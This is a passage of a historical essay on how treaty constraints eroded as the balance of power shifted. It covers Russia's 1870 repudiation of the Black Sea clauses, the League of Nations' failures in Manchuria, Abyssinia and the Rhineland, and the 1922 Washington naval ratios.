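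Article XI of the Treaty of Paris, which the London Times quoted in *Russia and the Treaties of 1856* (1870), neutralised the Black Sea, opening its waters and ports to the merchant ships of every nation and closing them to all warships. In Article XIII, Russia and the Ottoman Empire promised to keep no naval arsenals on the coast. A separate convention between them allowed a few small vessels. A press report of the time, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, gives the Russian limit as six steamships of up to 800 tons and four of up to 200, or 5,600 tons in total. Article XIV barred any change to this convention without the consent of all the treaty's signatories.

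The Ottomans formally accepted the same limits, but they could keep as many warships as they liked in the Turkish Straits and the Aegean, a short voyage away. Russia had no comparable base nearby. In April 1856 Britain, France and Austria signed a further treaty guaranteeing the settlement, so the ban depended on whether they would act against Russia.

The ban's military value was modest. Distefano (2004), in *Le Protocole de Londres du 17 janvier 1871*, points out that Russia's Black Sea fleet was still about as small as in 1871 when Russia next fought the Ottomans, later in the 1870s. He concludes that Russia mainly wanted to erase an insult. If so, the guarantors had little to gain by fighting for the ban, and its survival depended on how long Russia believed they might.

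### How the guarantors dropped out

Alexander Gorchakov, who became Russian foreign minister after the war, made removing these clauses his main aim. According to *Politics of Russia in Europe 1870-1875* (Kovačević, 2018), he first hoped for French help, but Napoleon III would not discuss the subject when the tsar visited Paris in 1867. In an oral agreement of 1868, Prussia promised to support Russia over the Black Sea, and Russia promised to stay neutral in a war between Prussia and France and to send 100,000 men to the Austrian border.

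In November 1866, a few months after Prussia defeated Austria, Gorchakov first proposed a unilateral declaration to a council under Tsar Alexander II. The war and finance ministers objected that the army, the fleet and the treasury were not ready, and the tsar reluctantly sided with the majority. Gorchakov tried again on 27 October 1870, the day Metz surrendered. The finance minister still urged caution, but this time the tsar backed the proposal. The council left two other grievances from 1856 out of the declaration: the loss of southern Bessarabia and the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands in the Baltic.

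The defeat of an already weak Austria in 1866 had not been enough to change the tsar's mind, but the defeat of France was. Gorchakov told the council that Austria-Hungary would not risk a conflict without France, that the Ottomans were unlikely to fight, and that Britain was isolated. He expected the opposition to amount to a "war on paper". He was right, although Nicholas I had been badly wrong when he made a similar guess about the other powers in 1853.

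Russia had not become much stronger. On Bairoch's estimates, its manufacturing output fell slightly relative to Britain's between 1860 and 1880. The power shift that freed Russia was the collapse of the coalition against it, which Russia had helped to bring about. In July 1870 Alexander warned the Austrian ambassador that he would send an army to the border if Austria turned against Prussia, and Austria stayed neutral. This hurt Russia badly later, because the same war gave it a powerful German Empire as a neighbour. Gorchakov was soon saying that Russia needed a strong France.

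The timing annoyed Bismarck, who was still at war. He had advised the Russians simply to build warships and wait for someone to complain. But Gorchakov wanted the other powers to acknowledge Russia's right to a fleet, and he did not trust Bismarck to remember his promise after the war. Prussia needed Russia to restrain Austria only while the fighting continued, so Gorchakov's influence in Berlin was about to shrink. Like the declining state in the bargaining models, he had reason to act before that happened, though he sent a letter instead of starting a war.

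### Gorchakov's circular

Gorchakov sent the circular to the Russian envoys in the signatories' capitals. The London Times' *Russia and the Treaty of 1856* (1870), an early English summary, sets out his argument in detail. He began by observing that recent events had altered the treaties on which the European balance was supposed to rest, so Russia had to consider its own position.

He then argued that the settlement left Russia less secure than the other parties. Neutralisation was meant to protect the Russian coast by keeping warships away from it. But Russia had disarmed, while the Ottomans kept a fleet in the Straits and Britain and France could assemble squadrons in the Mediterranean. A separate convention closed the Straits to warships only in peacetime, so in wartime an enemy could sail into a sea where Russia had almost nothing to stop it. This was a fair criticism of the treaty,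 but most of the inequality had been in the terms from the beginning, so it was hardly evidence that circumstances had changed since 1856.

Gorchakov next argued that others had already broken the treaty. Moldavia and Wallachia, which the treaty had defined as separate principalities under Ottoman suzerainty, had united and then accepted a foreign prince. The Ottoman government had consented and the great powers had let it happen; only the Russian representative had objected. Foreign warships had also passed through the Straits on various pretexts, and whole squadrons had entered the Black Sea.

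Lawyers of the time could take this argument seriously. Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist whose work European foreign ministries still consulted, had written that a state injured by the breach of a peace treaty could either declare the treaty broken or free itself only from the promises that corresponded to the violated article. Distefano therefore thinks Russia's attempt to drop part of the treaty was less fanciful than its critics claimed. The argument's weak point is that a ban on Russian warships did not obviously correspond to a promise about the government of Moldavia.

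Gorchakov's argument about technology was more clearly about change. He wrote that nobody had foreseen ironclad warships when the powers signed the treaty, and that these ships had widened the gap between a state that could have a modern fleet and one that could not.

He concluded that because the treaties' general clauses had been broken, the clauses that directly affected Russia could no longer be binding. Russia no longer considered itself bound by the limits on its sovereignty in the Black Sea, and it restored the same freedom to the sultan. It would keep to the treaty's general principles and was willing to negotiate about confirming or replacing them. But the circular presented the change in the Black Sea as already decided.

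### The British reply

Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, answered on 10 November. In his dispatch, which survives in Papers Past as *Earl Granvill's Reply to Brunnow*, he avoided the question of whether Russia's complaints were justified and argued that only the signatories together could release a party from a treaty. Russia had claimed that others had broken the terms, judged that claim itself, and released itself on that basis.

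Granville thought it made no difference that Russia was renouncing only a few articles. A state entitled to cancel one term on its own judgment, he argued, could cancel them all, so its promise to observe the rest was only a statement of present intentions, which it could withdraw whenever it liked. If every signatory had this right, treaties would bind nobody. He added that if Russia had asked, Britain would have been willing to examine with the other signatories whether changed circumstances made the terms too severe.

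Austria-Hungary responded in much the same way. Its foreign minister, Count Beust, said that a state wanting a change should ask the other parties for a revision, though he did not claim that treaties should last for ever. His government was in an awkward position because it had annulled its concordat with the Holy See only that July, partly on the ground that conditions had changed.

Gorchakov called Granville's dispatch a dissertation on the law of nations. He risked little by dismissing it, because Britain had found no ally for a war. Odo Russell, the British representative at Prussian headquarters, told Bismarck that Britain would go to war for the sanctity of treaties with or without allies, a claim the historian A. J. P. Taylor considered an exaggeration. According to Kovačević, Britain also asked whether Prussia would stay neutral if British relations with Russia worsened, and received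 a vague answer.

### The London conference

Bismarck proposed a conference, which let him keep his promise to Russia without allowing the other powers to discuss his war with France. Britain and Austria-Hungary agreed to come provided that nobody had settled the outcome in advance, while Russia agreed on the condition that the conference merely confirm Russia's decision.

At the first session, on 17 January 1871, the delegates signed a declaration of principle before they discussed the Black Sea. The declaration states that it is an essential principle of the law of nations that no power can free itself from a treaty, or modify its terms, without the consent of the other parties by friendly agreement. Russia signed along with Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain, Italy and the Ottoman Empire. The French delegate, the duc de Broglie, arrived only for the last session in March and said that he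 personally saw no sufficient reason to change the terms of 1856.

When the discussion turned to those terms, the Russian delegate, Baron Brunnow, no longer mentioned earlier breaches. Distefano suggests that this was partly tact, since the foreign prince who ruled the united principalities was a Hohenzollern, like the king of Prussia, and Prussia was Russia's sponsor. Brunnow relied on the passage of time instead. He said that the words "in perpetuity" had been a poor choice, and Granville conceded that he had a point. The Ottoman delegate answered that fifteen years was too short a time to have weakened the reasons for the ban, but then revealed that he had instructions to negotiate if his government received guarantees and compensation.

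The treaty of 13 March 1871 abolished Articles XI, XIII and XIV and the convention on ship numbers. In exchange, its second article allowed the sultan to open the Straits in peacetime to the warships of friendly and allied powers if he thought this necessary to uphold the rest of the Treaty of Paris. Britain and Austria-Hungary had also wanted naval bases on Ottoman territory, but the Russians and the Ottomans refused. One of Gorchakov's complaints had been that a hostile navy could reach Russia's Black Sea coast. Russia had now won the right to a fleet there, but the new rule made the coast slightly easier to reach.

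### Did the powers save the rule?

In one reading, the powers gave way on the Black Sea to save the principle that treaties change only by consent. The English jurist W. E. Hall accepted that Russia had received what it had tried to take, as a reward for submitting to the law. But he attributed the concession to politics and thought it left the legal principle intact. Distefano goes further and treats the declaration as a form of reparation, since Russia had to sign a text condemning the method it had used.

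The French jurist Louis Renault called the conference a "diplomatic comedy". In this second reading, the declaration let the other governments save face over a result they could not prevent. J. L. Brierly, a British international lawyer, made the related criticism that the powers had refused to face a real problem, which was how to release states from oppressive or obsolete treaties without letting them break treaties at will.

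The sequence of events favours Renault on the main point. Russia never formally withdrew the circular, and it attended the conference only on a condition that ruled out restoring the ban. There is no sign that it would have given up its claim to a fleet if the delegates had refused their consent. Russia had already asked for a revision through the proper procedure several times without success, and because every signatory had to agree, France alone could have blocked one. John Stuart Mill argued at the time that a term unfit to last for ever would have to end at some point, and that "No time being fixed, Russia fixed her own time".

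The declaration still had some effect. Russia wanted recognition more than ships, and only the other signatories could grant it. This gave them bargaining power even though they were not prepared to fight, and Russia accepted the new rule for the Straits as part of the settlement. The need for consent did not protect the ban, but it probably helped the other powers get something in return for giving it up.

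States that later set aside treaty terms faced very different consequences. In 1886 Russia announced that it was ending the free-port status of Batum, on the Black Sea, which the Treaty of Berlin had established in 1878. Only Britain reacted, citing the declaration of 1871, and Russia conceded nothing. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which the same treaty had allowed it only to occupy and administer. All the other parties protested, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, invoked the declaration in Parliament. Austria-Hungary kept the territory, but it compensated the Ottomans and obtained the other signatories' consent afterwards. In 1935 the Council of the League of Nations repeated the declaration almost word for word when it condemned German rearmament, but Germany continued to rearm.

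### What later lawyers made of it

International lawyers have mostly cited the episode in arguments about *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can end a treaty. As Paul (1970) explains in *The Doctrine "rebus sic stantibus" in International Treaties*, Georg Schwarzenberger read the declaration, which seems at first to reject the doctrine altogether, as allowing a state to plead changed circumstances but not to release itself unilaterally. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti had drawn the same distinction. Lord McNair thought the case was more about unilateral denunciation than changed circumstances, though he ranked the declaration among the fundamental statements of international law.

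Distefano traces this distinction into modern law. In a 1973 fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International Court of Justice held that changed circumstances entitle a party to ask for a treaty's termination and, if another party objects, to have a competent body decide. They never entitle a party to end the treaty alone and beyond challenge. Granville had demanded something close to this, but no such body existed in 1870. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention of 1969, which contains the modern version of the doctrine, also comes with a procedure for notifying the other parties and handling their objections.

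Hersch Lauterpacht was more sceptical of the doctrine. In a 1933 passage quoted in Kulaga (2019), *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, he wrote that states which broke treaties in its name had not been fighting for survival. Their conduct fitted the doctrine only if a change of circumstances included any shift in power that let a state drop a burden with impunity. The Black Sea case matches his description well. Gorchakov discussed ironclads and Moldavia at length in his circular but never mentioned the French defeat that had made it safe to send. Distefano suggests that this defeat was perhaps the real fundamental change of circumstances. But if the law accepted such a defeat as grounds for release, a state could escape any treaty once the powers that guaranteed it had become too weak to object.

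## The League of Nations, 1919–1939

The League of Nations was the first permanent organisation whose members promised to protect one another from attack. It began work in January 1920, and its founding text, the Covenant, was the first part of the peace treaties that ended the First World War. The Covenant allowed a state to ask an international assembly to recommend the reconsideration of an outdated treaty, a procedure that had not existed when Russia wanted to escape the Black Sea clauses. No state ever obtained a revision this way. Between 1931 and 1936, the members that wanted to preserve the order let Japan, Italy and Germany each overturn part of it by force or by openly breaking treaties.

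A power shift does not fit the dates of the League's collapse well. Germany went from near-disarmament in 1919 to military dominance in central Europe by 1938, but it was probably still weaker than Britain and France combined when it remilitarized the Rhineland in March 1936. Italy was much weaker than Britain when it defied the League in 1935.

### The balance of 1919

The peace treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription and a German air force. But Germany still had more than 60 million people, against about 39 million in France, and most of its factories had survived because the fighting in the west had taken place in France and Belgium. Germany was weak largely because of treaty terms that other countries would have to enforce.

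Russia had tied down much of the German army until 1917, but in 1919 it was fighting a civil war and took no part in the peace conference. Poland, Czechoslovakia and their neighbours owed their borders to the almost simultaneous collapse of the German, Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires, and Germany and Russia were likely to recover.

The drafters expected the United States to supply the missing strength. The US State Department's *Annex* to the Covenant lists the country first among the original members, and Article 5 asked the American president to summon the first meetings. The Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920, partly because many senators feared that the League could take the country into a war without a vote of Congress. An Anglo-American promise to defend France, which had persuaded the French to drop their demand for a separate Rhineland, lapsed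 as well. That left Britain and France as the main defenders of the settlement. The Council's other two permanent members, Italy and Japan, both thought the peace conference had given them too little.

An exchange in 1919 also gave Germany a lasting argument against its own disarmament. In May, the German delegation offered to accept most of the military limits if Germany could join the League as an equal and the limits began a general reduction of armaments, according to the US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The Allies replied in June that German disarmament would make a general reduction easier, and that they intended to open negotiations on one. They did not hold a general disarmament conference until 1932.

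### What the members had promised

Under Article 10, members pledged to respect one another's territory and independence and protect them against outside aggression. If aggression occurred, the Council would "advise" on how to meet this obligation, so the article did not commit any member to a particular action.

Article 16 was stricter. Members had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the Council, and wait three months after the result before going to war. A member that went to war in breach of these rules was treated as having attacked all the others, which had to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council could only recommend how much military force each member should contribute. Governments soon doubted even the economic obligations. In October 1921 the Assembly, where every member had one vote, adopted amendments that would have let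 the Council give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred and allow members to delay sanctions that would hurt them. Too few states ratified the amendments for them to take effect, but members acted on the understanding that each would judge for itself whether Article 16 applied.

Article 5 required the agreement of every member present for most decisions of the Council or the Assembly. The main exception was a report on a dispute under Article 15, where the votes of the parties did not count. A state accused of aggression could therefore block a Council order to withdraw, but not a report that condemned its actions.

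The Covenant did allow for some change. Germany received a permanent seat on the Council in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934, and the number of elected seats rose in steps from four to eleven. However, after failing to get a permanent seat of its own, Brazil gave notice in 1926 that it would leave. Article 8 called for arms reduction plans that members would revise at least every ten years, but they never agreed on a first plan. Article 19 let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties "which have become inapplicable" and to consider international conditions that might endanger peace.

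### Article 19 in use

States invoked Article 19 in only two cases, according to *Abolition of China's Unequal Treaties and the Search for Regional Stability* (Ku, 1994). Bolivia and Peru made the first attempt in 1920, over treaties they had signed with Chile. Bolivia's 1904 treaty confirmed the loss of its coast in an earlier war. In the Assembly in September 1921, Chile argued that Article 19 did not apply because the treaty had already been carried out. *League and Treaties*, a Press Association cable from Geneva, reports that Chile also protested against the use of the League to recover territory surrendered 17 years earlier. A committee of jurists then found Bolivia's request out of order because only the parties to a treaty could modify it.

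Article 19 offered only advice, and Bolivia had asked for more. But Chile could have voted against advice too. Chile's argument would also have exempted most territorial settlements from Article 19, including the borders of 1919, because the parties to such a treaty usually carry it out within a few years by handing over the land.

China objected to the "unequal treaties", under which foreigners in China answered to their own consuls and China could not set its own customs duties. Its delegate, Chao-Hsin Chu, put the case to the Assembly on 11 September 1925, in a speech that opens the Chinese delegation's pamphlet *Revision of Unequal Treaties* (1925). Three days later China presented a draft resolution that mentioned Article 19. The text that reached the Assembly on 22 September referred only to "the spirit of the Covenant" and expressed hope that a coming conference of the interested states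 would find a solution.

In 1929 another Chinese delegate, C. C. Wu, proposed a committee to study how to make the article effective. He told fellow delegates that some governments feared that reviewing China's treaties would undermine other treaties on which stability depended. Germany supported him, which Ku thinks may have hurt his case, since everyone knew that Germany wanted to revise the Treaty of Versailles. The Assembly did not adopt even this modest proposal.

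Meanwhile, on 6 November 1926, China had unilaterally ended its 1865 treaty with Belgium, arguing that circumstances had changed, and Belgium sued it at the world court in The Hague. All Souls College's *Unshackled?* (2026), a summary of work by the historian Lucas Tse, describes how China's leading lawyers looked for peaceful ways out of such treaties and found that each depended on the powers that held privileges under them. Turkey had got rid of similar foreign privileges in 1923 after winning a war. Britain and the United States gave up theirs in China only in 1943, when they needed it as an ally against Japan.

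Peaceful revision was still possible outside the League. At the Washington Conference of 1921–1922, China recovered the leased territory in Shantung that the peace conference had let Japan keep. Under strong American pressure, China and Japan settled the question in 36 meetings, with American and British observers present. Ku argues that the outside powers helped or hindered China depending on what they thought would keep the region stable, and at Washington they were worried about Japan.

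Majority voting would not have been enough to make Article 19 work, although the unanimity rule is the simplest explanation for its failure. The political scientist Pitman Potter, whom Ku quotes, thought somebody also had to promote revision and perhaps enforce it, but the Covenant left the actual changes to the states concerned. A state that needed the Assembly's help had little to offer the states that would lose by a revision. If it was strong enough to frighten them, it could negotiate with them directly or break the treaty. Germany belonged to the League for years without formally invoking the article.

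### Manchuria, 1931–1933

In Paris in 1919, President Woodrow Wilson told the disappointed Chinese delegates that the League would protect their country's territory and give other states a right to intervene on its behalf. That assurance was tested on 18 September 1931, when Japanese officers blew up part of a Japanese-run railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy Manchuria. A telegram summarised in the US State Department's *List of Papers* shows that by the next day the Chinese diplomat Wellington Koo was suggesting action by the League, or American-led talks under the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, whose signatories had promised to respect China's independence.

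Article 10 clearly covered the case, but Article 16 might not have, because neither side had declared war and Japan described its operations as self-defence. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for a Japanese withdrawal by a fixed date, but Japan's opposing vote defeated the resolution. The Council then sent a commission under the British peer Lord Lytton. China had the dispute moved to the Assembly, where Japan's vote would not count, and on 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan. Its members agreed not to recognise the new regime in Manchuria, but never declared that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and so never triggered sanctions.

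The leading members could have stopped buying Japanese goods or sent a fleet. The United States was Japan's largest customer, mainly for silk, but it was outside the League, and President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions because he thought they could lead to war. An embargo without the Americans would have hurt Japan less and left Britain to face any retaliation. Britain was poorly placed to do so. It had abandoned the gold standard three days after the Mukden explosion, its naval base at Singapore was unfinished, and its military chiefs warned in early 1932 that its eastern possessions were badly exposed. The British government also did not think Manchuria was worth a war.

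Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the League on 27 March 1933 and left two years later. The Covenant allowed a member to leave only if it had fulfilled all its obligations, but nobody enforced this condition against Japan.

A power shift explains little about Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Japan was already the strongest state in East Asia in 1919, and the League had never had enough force there to stop it.

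### Abyssinia, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia (then usually called Abyssinia in Europe) on 3 October 1935. Four days later, Council members found that Italy had violated Article 12, the promise to submit disputes before fighting. This time Article 16 clearly applied. About 50 states joined in sanctions, which began on 18 November. They stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports to Italy of some materials, including rubber and tin, but not oil, coal or steel.

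Britain could have gone much further. It had by far the stronger navy, and it controlled the Suez Canal, which Italian troopships had to pass through. The Admiralty expected to win a war with Italy but did not want to lose ships it might soon need against Japan or Germany. Closing the canal would also have broken a treaty that kept it open in war as well as peace. France was also cautious. It had settled its colonial disputes with Italy in January 1935 and was counting on Italian help against Germany, which threatened France far more than Italy threatened Britain.

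An oil embargo was a less drastic option. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that it would take about three and a half months to become effective if every other supplier joined and the United States kept its sales at their earlier level. On that estimate, an embargo imposed with the first sanctions in November would have taken effect in early March, two months before Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital. But the League could not bind the United States, and Benito Mussolini had let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war.

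While the sanctions were in force, the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to offer Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked in December 1935, and the public outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign. Addis Ababa fell on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted sanctions on 15 July. Britain and France had antagonised Italy without saving Ethiopia. Italy gave notice on 11 December 1937 that it would leave the League, and its membership ended two years later.

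The power-shift explanation applies indirectly here. Italy had not outgrown Britain, but the rise of Germany and Japan had made British ships and Italian divisions more valuable elsewhere. A growing threat from some states can weaken the enforcement of an agreement against another state whose power is not growing.

### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops and fortifications from the land west of the Rhine and from a 50-kilometre strip east of it. France could therefore march into the industrial heart of western Germany if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia. Germany accepted the demilitarized zone voluntarily in the Locarno treaties of 1925, with Britain and Italy as guarantors.

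Germany had already left the disarmament conference on 14 October 1933, arguing that the well-armed states had refused to keep their 1919 promise to disarm. Five days later it gave notice that it would leave the League, and its membership ended on 21 October 1935. Its complaint had some merit, but the conference was then discussing a programme that would have given Germany the equality it demanded.

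On 7 March 1936 about 20,000 German soldiers entered the demilitarized Rhineland, and only a few thousand of them crossed the Rhine. Adolf Hitler claimed that France had broken the Locarno treaties first by making a pact with the Soviet Union. Gorchakov had used the same kind of argument in 1870. Hitler also offered to return to the League.

The Covenant's sanctions did not clearly apply, because Germany had moved troops within its own territory and had attacked nobody. Locarno, however, required the guarantors to help France immediately against a flagrant breach and, in less urgent cases, to wait for the League's Council to confirm the violation.

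France had a larger trained army and could have entered the Rhineland, but its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, had no plan for a small, quick operation. He told ministers that serious action would require mobilisation, and he greatly overestimated the German force. A caretaker government was in office, an election was weeks away and the franc was under pressure. The British government told the French it would not support military action, and much of the British public saw no harm in German troops occupying German soil. Italy, the other guarantor, was still under League sanctions. The Council met in London and declared on 19 March that Germany had broken its treaties, but imposed no penalty.

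Hitler reportedly said that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. Historians have questioned this, since some German units had orders to resist as they fell back. Even so, Germany could hardly have won a war against France that spring. France's opportunity soon passed, because once Germany had fortified the border, France could no longer threaten western German industry without unacceptable losses. In this respect, the Rhineland resembled the mountain pass in Powell's account of bargaining.

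### How far power had shifted

The usual figures come from the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which collects earlier estimates. These are the shares of world manufacturing output, in per cent:

| | 1929 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.3 | 28.7 |
| Soviet Union | 5.0 | 17.6 |
| Germany | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| Britain | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| France | 6.6 | 4.5 |
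| Japan | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Italy | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The choice of years matters because the United States was in a sharp recession in 1938, which reduced its share and raised everyone else's. The Soviet Union gained the most, and German output rose from 1.7 to 2.9 times that of France.

Britain and France together had 16.0 per cent in 1929, slightly less than the 16.9 per cent of Germany, Italy and Japan. With the United States, they would have had 59.3 per cent. On this measure, the League lost far more when the Senate rejected the treaty than from any change in the 1930s. Even in 1938, Britain, France and the Soviet Union together had 31.3 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for Germany, Italy and Japan.

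Military spending changed much faster. Kennedy gives these figures in millions of current dollars:

| | 1930 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 162 | 452 | 709 | 1,607 | 2,332 | 7,415 |
| Japan | 218 | 183 | 292 | 300 | 313 | 1,740 |
| Italy | 266 | 351 | 455 | 966 | 1,149 | 746 |
| Soviet Union | 722 | 707 | 3,479 | 5,517 | 2,933 | 5,429 |
| Britain | 512 | 333 | 540 | 646 | 892 | 1,863 |
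| France | 498 | 524 | 707 | 867 | 995 | 919 |

Exchange rates distort these numbers. The pound lost value in 1931 and the dollar in 1933–1934, which explains some of the apparent fall in British spending and some of the later rise everywhere. The Soviet figures are the least reliable, and their mid-decade swings probably reflect the conversion from roubles more than changes in the army.

In March 1936 the military balance was shifting toward Germany but still favored Britain and France. Germany had outspent the two together for the first time in 1935, by a small margin, but spending takes years to produce trained soldiers and working equipment. From 1933 to 1935 Germany spent $2.8 billion, while Britain and France together spent $3.6 billion. They had also started with intact armed forces, while Germany had started with an army of 100,000 men. By 1938 Germany was spending 2.7 times as much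 as both together.

### Why the defenders did not act

In bargaining theory, this is when a declining state should be most tempted to fight. France could see its position getting worse, yet neither it nor Britain seriously considered preventive war. Powell's condition suggests one reason. If a war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in power would make it worth fighting. Governments that remembered 1914–1918 may well have expected destruction on that scale.

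Their forecasts also differed from what we would now infer from the spending figures. British leaders greatly overestimated what German bombers could do in 1936, and they expected their own rearmament to improve their position by about 1939. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy have argued that appeasement was largely a way of buying time, so on this view Britain did not think it was giving up its best chance to fight. Hitler also expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would decline after 1943–1945, which gave him a reason to use it sooner.

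Lack of will is therefore part of the explanation. It came partly from fear of another war and partly from mistaken estimates. It also came from the weakness that Slantchev saw in collective security. Fifty governments could vote for sanctions knowing that Britain and France would do most of any fighting for Ethiopia.

The absence of the United States mattered most for economic sanctions. Article 16 would have obliged it, as a member, to stop selling oil to Italy, but not to fight. As a permanent member of the Council, it could also have vetoed the Council's advice under Article 10. American membership would have made little difference to France's decision in March 1936 not to resist Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland, since France and Britain had enough troops of their own. The League had its most members, 58, from September 1934 to February 1935, after Japan and Germany had given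 notice of withdrawal.

The Depression helps explain the timing. It brought down moderate governments in Germany and Japan and made Britain and France reluctant to spend on arms or give up trade. But it did not create the dissatisfied states' grievances, and Britain was already recovering when it declined to act in 1935 and 1936.

### Carr and the problem of peaceful change

The British writer E. H. Carr, a former diplomat who had worked on League affairs, offered a more basic criticism in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He argued that states satisfied with the settlement assumed everyone had an interest in preserving it, and condemned any challenge as an attack on peace. Dissatisfied states saw this as only a defence of other countries' gains. Law could not resolve the conflict, because it protected the existing rights that dissatisfied states objected to.

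Carr compared the problem to industrial relations. Employers made concessions because workers could strike, and over time both sides came to accept bargaining instead of open conflict. He thought international change would likewise have to reflect the challenger's power, with some shared idea of fairness limiting what the challenger could demand. This explains the failure of Article 19 well, since the article put no pressure on satisfied states to make the concessions it called for.

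Lawyers also struggled with how to adapt the international legal order to shifts in power. *Hans Morgenthau, Peaceful Change, and the Origins of American Realism* (Imlay, 2024) describes how the German jurist Hans Morgenthau warned in 1933 that discontented states might use force to bring a static legal order back into line with the balance of power. Morgenthau wanted legal norms elastic enough to prevent this but could not say what they would be. Imlay finds that American jurists debated the question at length in the 1930s without solving it either.

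Carr's argument is less convincing about what would have satisfied Germany. Germany's democratic governments won some concessions, including lower reparations and the early departure of Allied troops from the Rhineland in 1930. But the other powers recognised Germany's equal right to armaments only in December 1932, less than two months before Hitler took office. Earlier concessions might have helped those governments survive, but Hitler's aims went well beyond revising the Treaty of Versailles. In his first edition, Carr treated the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Germany the border regions of Czechoslovakia, as the nearest recent approach to peaceful change. Germany occupied Prague the following March, and Carr removed the passage from the 1946 edition. The interwar idea of peaceful change has since had what *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations* (Kristensen, 2019) calls a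 "troubled relationship to appeasement".

In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland without the consent of the other treaty powers. A month later Turkey asked the other parties to the 1923 peace for permission to fortify the Turkish Straits, which that peace had demilitarised. A conference at Montreux agreed in July. Turkey had given no sign of wanting anyone else's territory, and Britain, which was worried about Italy, wanted Turkey as a friend.

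## The naval ratios of 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 put a balance of power into numbers. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy each accepted a ceiling on their total tonnage of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the usual measure of naval strength. The American edition of the text, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these limits:

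| | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Share of the American ceiling | Aircraft-carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 10 |

The capital-ship ceilings applied to replacements, so the fleets would reach the agreed balance only later. Britain began with about 580,000 tons and the United States with about 500,000. A schedule of scrapping and rebuilding was to bring the American, British and Japanese fleets to 15, 15 and 9 ships by 1936.

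### How the negotiators reached the numbers

In 1921 the United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan wanted eight modern ships of each type, and Britain was planning four very large ships. All three economies were in a slump, and British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921 alone. The naval historian John Maurer reports in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, that Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. The United States could best afford a naval race, but Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a conference to stop it.

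On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by proposing an immediate halt to building capital ships and naming the ships that each navy should scrap. He based his ratios on the existing fleets, with some allowance for unfinished ships. Under the final treaty, the United States gave up 15 old ships and 13 unfinished ones, two of which it could convert into aircraft carriers. In return it gained equality with Britain without paying for a larger fleet. This fits Chadefaux's argument that a state can bargain away part of its future strength. The bargain was easier to make because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

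The hardest question was Japan's share. Japanese planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. The historian Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), traces this figure to intelligence reports that the US Navy thought it needed a superiority of at least three to two, or 1.5 to 1, to advance across the Pacific. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, just below that requirement. At 60 per cent it would be 1.67 to 1, just above it. Officers on both sides had studied the same naval theorists and accepted much the same arithmetic, so ten percentage points seemed to decide whether the United States could attack Japan.

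Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 per cent anyway, because he thought Japan could not win a building race. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised in Article XIX not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Japan accepted the same restriction on several of its own islands. According to Maurer, Hughes agreed because he did not expect Congress to pay for such bases in peacetime. Without them, an American fleet would have had to fight far from any major dockyard, so the ratio understated Japan's strength close to home.

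The Americans also knew much of Japan's negotiating position because the Cipher Bureau, a small code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. The US National Security Agency's history of the bureau, *The Black Chamber* (2021), credits the decrypts with helping to move Japan to its minimum position, but rates their importance as mixed because some came late and repeated what the press had already reported.

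The decrypts probably made it easier for Hughes to hold firm, but they may not have changed the result much. Within about a week of Hughes's speech, newspapers carried a statement attributed to Kato that asked for only "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes quoted it in a telegram to Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). In Asada's account, Kato had decided as soon as he heard the American proposal that Japan would have to accept it.

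Japan won its argument to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain received compensation (Naval Gazing, 2018). The United States completed two similar ships that were almost finished, and Britain built two new ones.

### Clauses for a changing balance

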